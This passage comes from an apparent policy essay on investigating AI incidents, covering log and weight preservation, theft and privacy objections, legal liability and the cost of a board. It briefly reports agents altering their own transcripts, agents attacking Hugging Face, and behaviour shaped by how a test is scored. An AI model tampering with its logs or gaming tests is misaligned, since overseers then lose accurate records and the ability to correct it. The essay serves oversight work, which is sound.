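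Rerunning a model from its logs will seldom reproduce the original events exactly. Models usually generate text partly at random, and small differences in hardware or software can change an answer. Investigators can tolerate this variation if they want to know how often a model does something. It is much harder to recreate hundreds of agents that respond to one another, or websites that have since changed. The logs may also be false. Agents had altered some of the transcripts that METR studied, and a rerun from an altered transcript would start from a situation that never existed. Logs therefore need to be stored where the agents cannot edit them.

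In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released, and of future models that it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models and the possibility that models have interests of their own. The promise was not designed for accident investigation, and it does not cover logs or the software that connected the model to its tools. It also does not give outsiders the right to run the weights. An experimental model used only in tests might not count as significantly used inside the company. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an OpenAI model of this kind.

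Storing a model's weights is cheap. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, whereas the NTSB needed a hangar for the wreckage of TWA Flight 800. Running an old model costs much more because it requires many specialized chips and software that still works with them. A company could reasonably keep the weights and run them only when an investigator asks.

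### Objections

Stored weights could be stolen, and a thief could use them without the company's usual safeguards. An archive of dangerous models would be a valuable target. This risk is a good reason to avoid sending copies to several agencies, but it doesn't justify destroying the only copy. The company can keep the weights encrypted and offline, and investigators can run their experiments on its premises.

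Logs may contain customers' private conversations, so a law that required companies to keep everything for years would expose more people if the logs leaked. Records of internal tests contain far fewer of these conversations, and many of the most worrying incidents of 2026 began in such tests. Companies could keep test logs for several years and preserve customers' logs only after an alert or a report of harm.

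Companies also fear that candor will help someone sue them, and California's case against OpenAI gives them a recent example. Egan and Nie favor stable legal protection for companies that share information. The opposite worry is that companies could use confidential reporting to hide their failures. In an open letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups argue that voluntary openness lets companies decide how much to reveal, and they ask for compulsory independent audits. A law can protect reports and still punish companies that hide incidents, as Moran's penalties for not reporting would, but the public would have to trust the government to use reports that the public cannot see.

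A board would cost little by the AI industry's standards. The NTSB has a budget of $145 million and the Chemical Safety Board about $14 million. Hiring may be harder than covering the other costs, since people who understand these models can earn far more at the companies that build them. The cyber board dealt with this by borrowing part-time members. The NTSB borrows specialists from the companies involved but has its own staff do the analysis, which is probably the better arrangement for AI.

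If a board took 18 months to investigate, as the NTSB did over the missing door plug, some of its findings might be useless because nobody still used the model. The board could publish urgent recommendations earlier, and METR needed only four weeks from agreeing terms to publishing its report. Some lessons will also outlast the model. A later system may not use a message board or be influenced by how a test is scored, but its developer will still need to decide who can stop a run and check whether the people who restart it have seen the previous alert.
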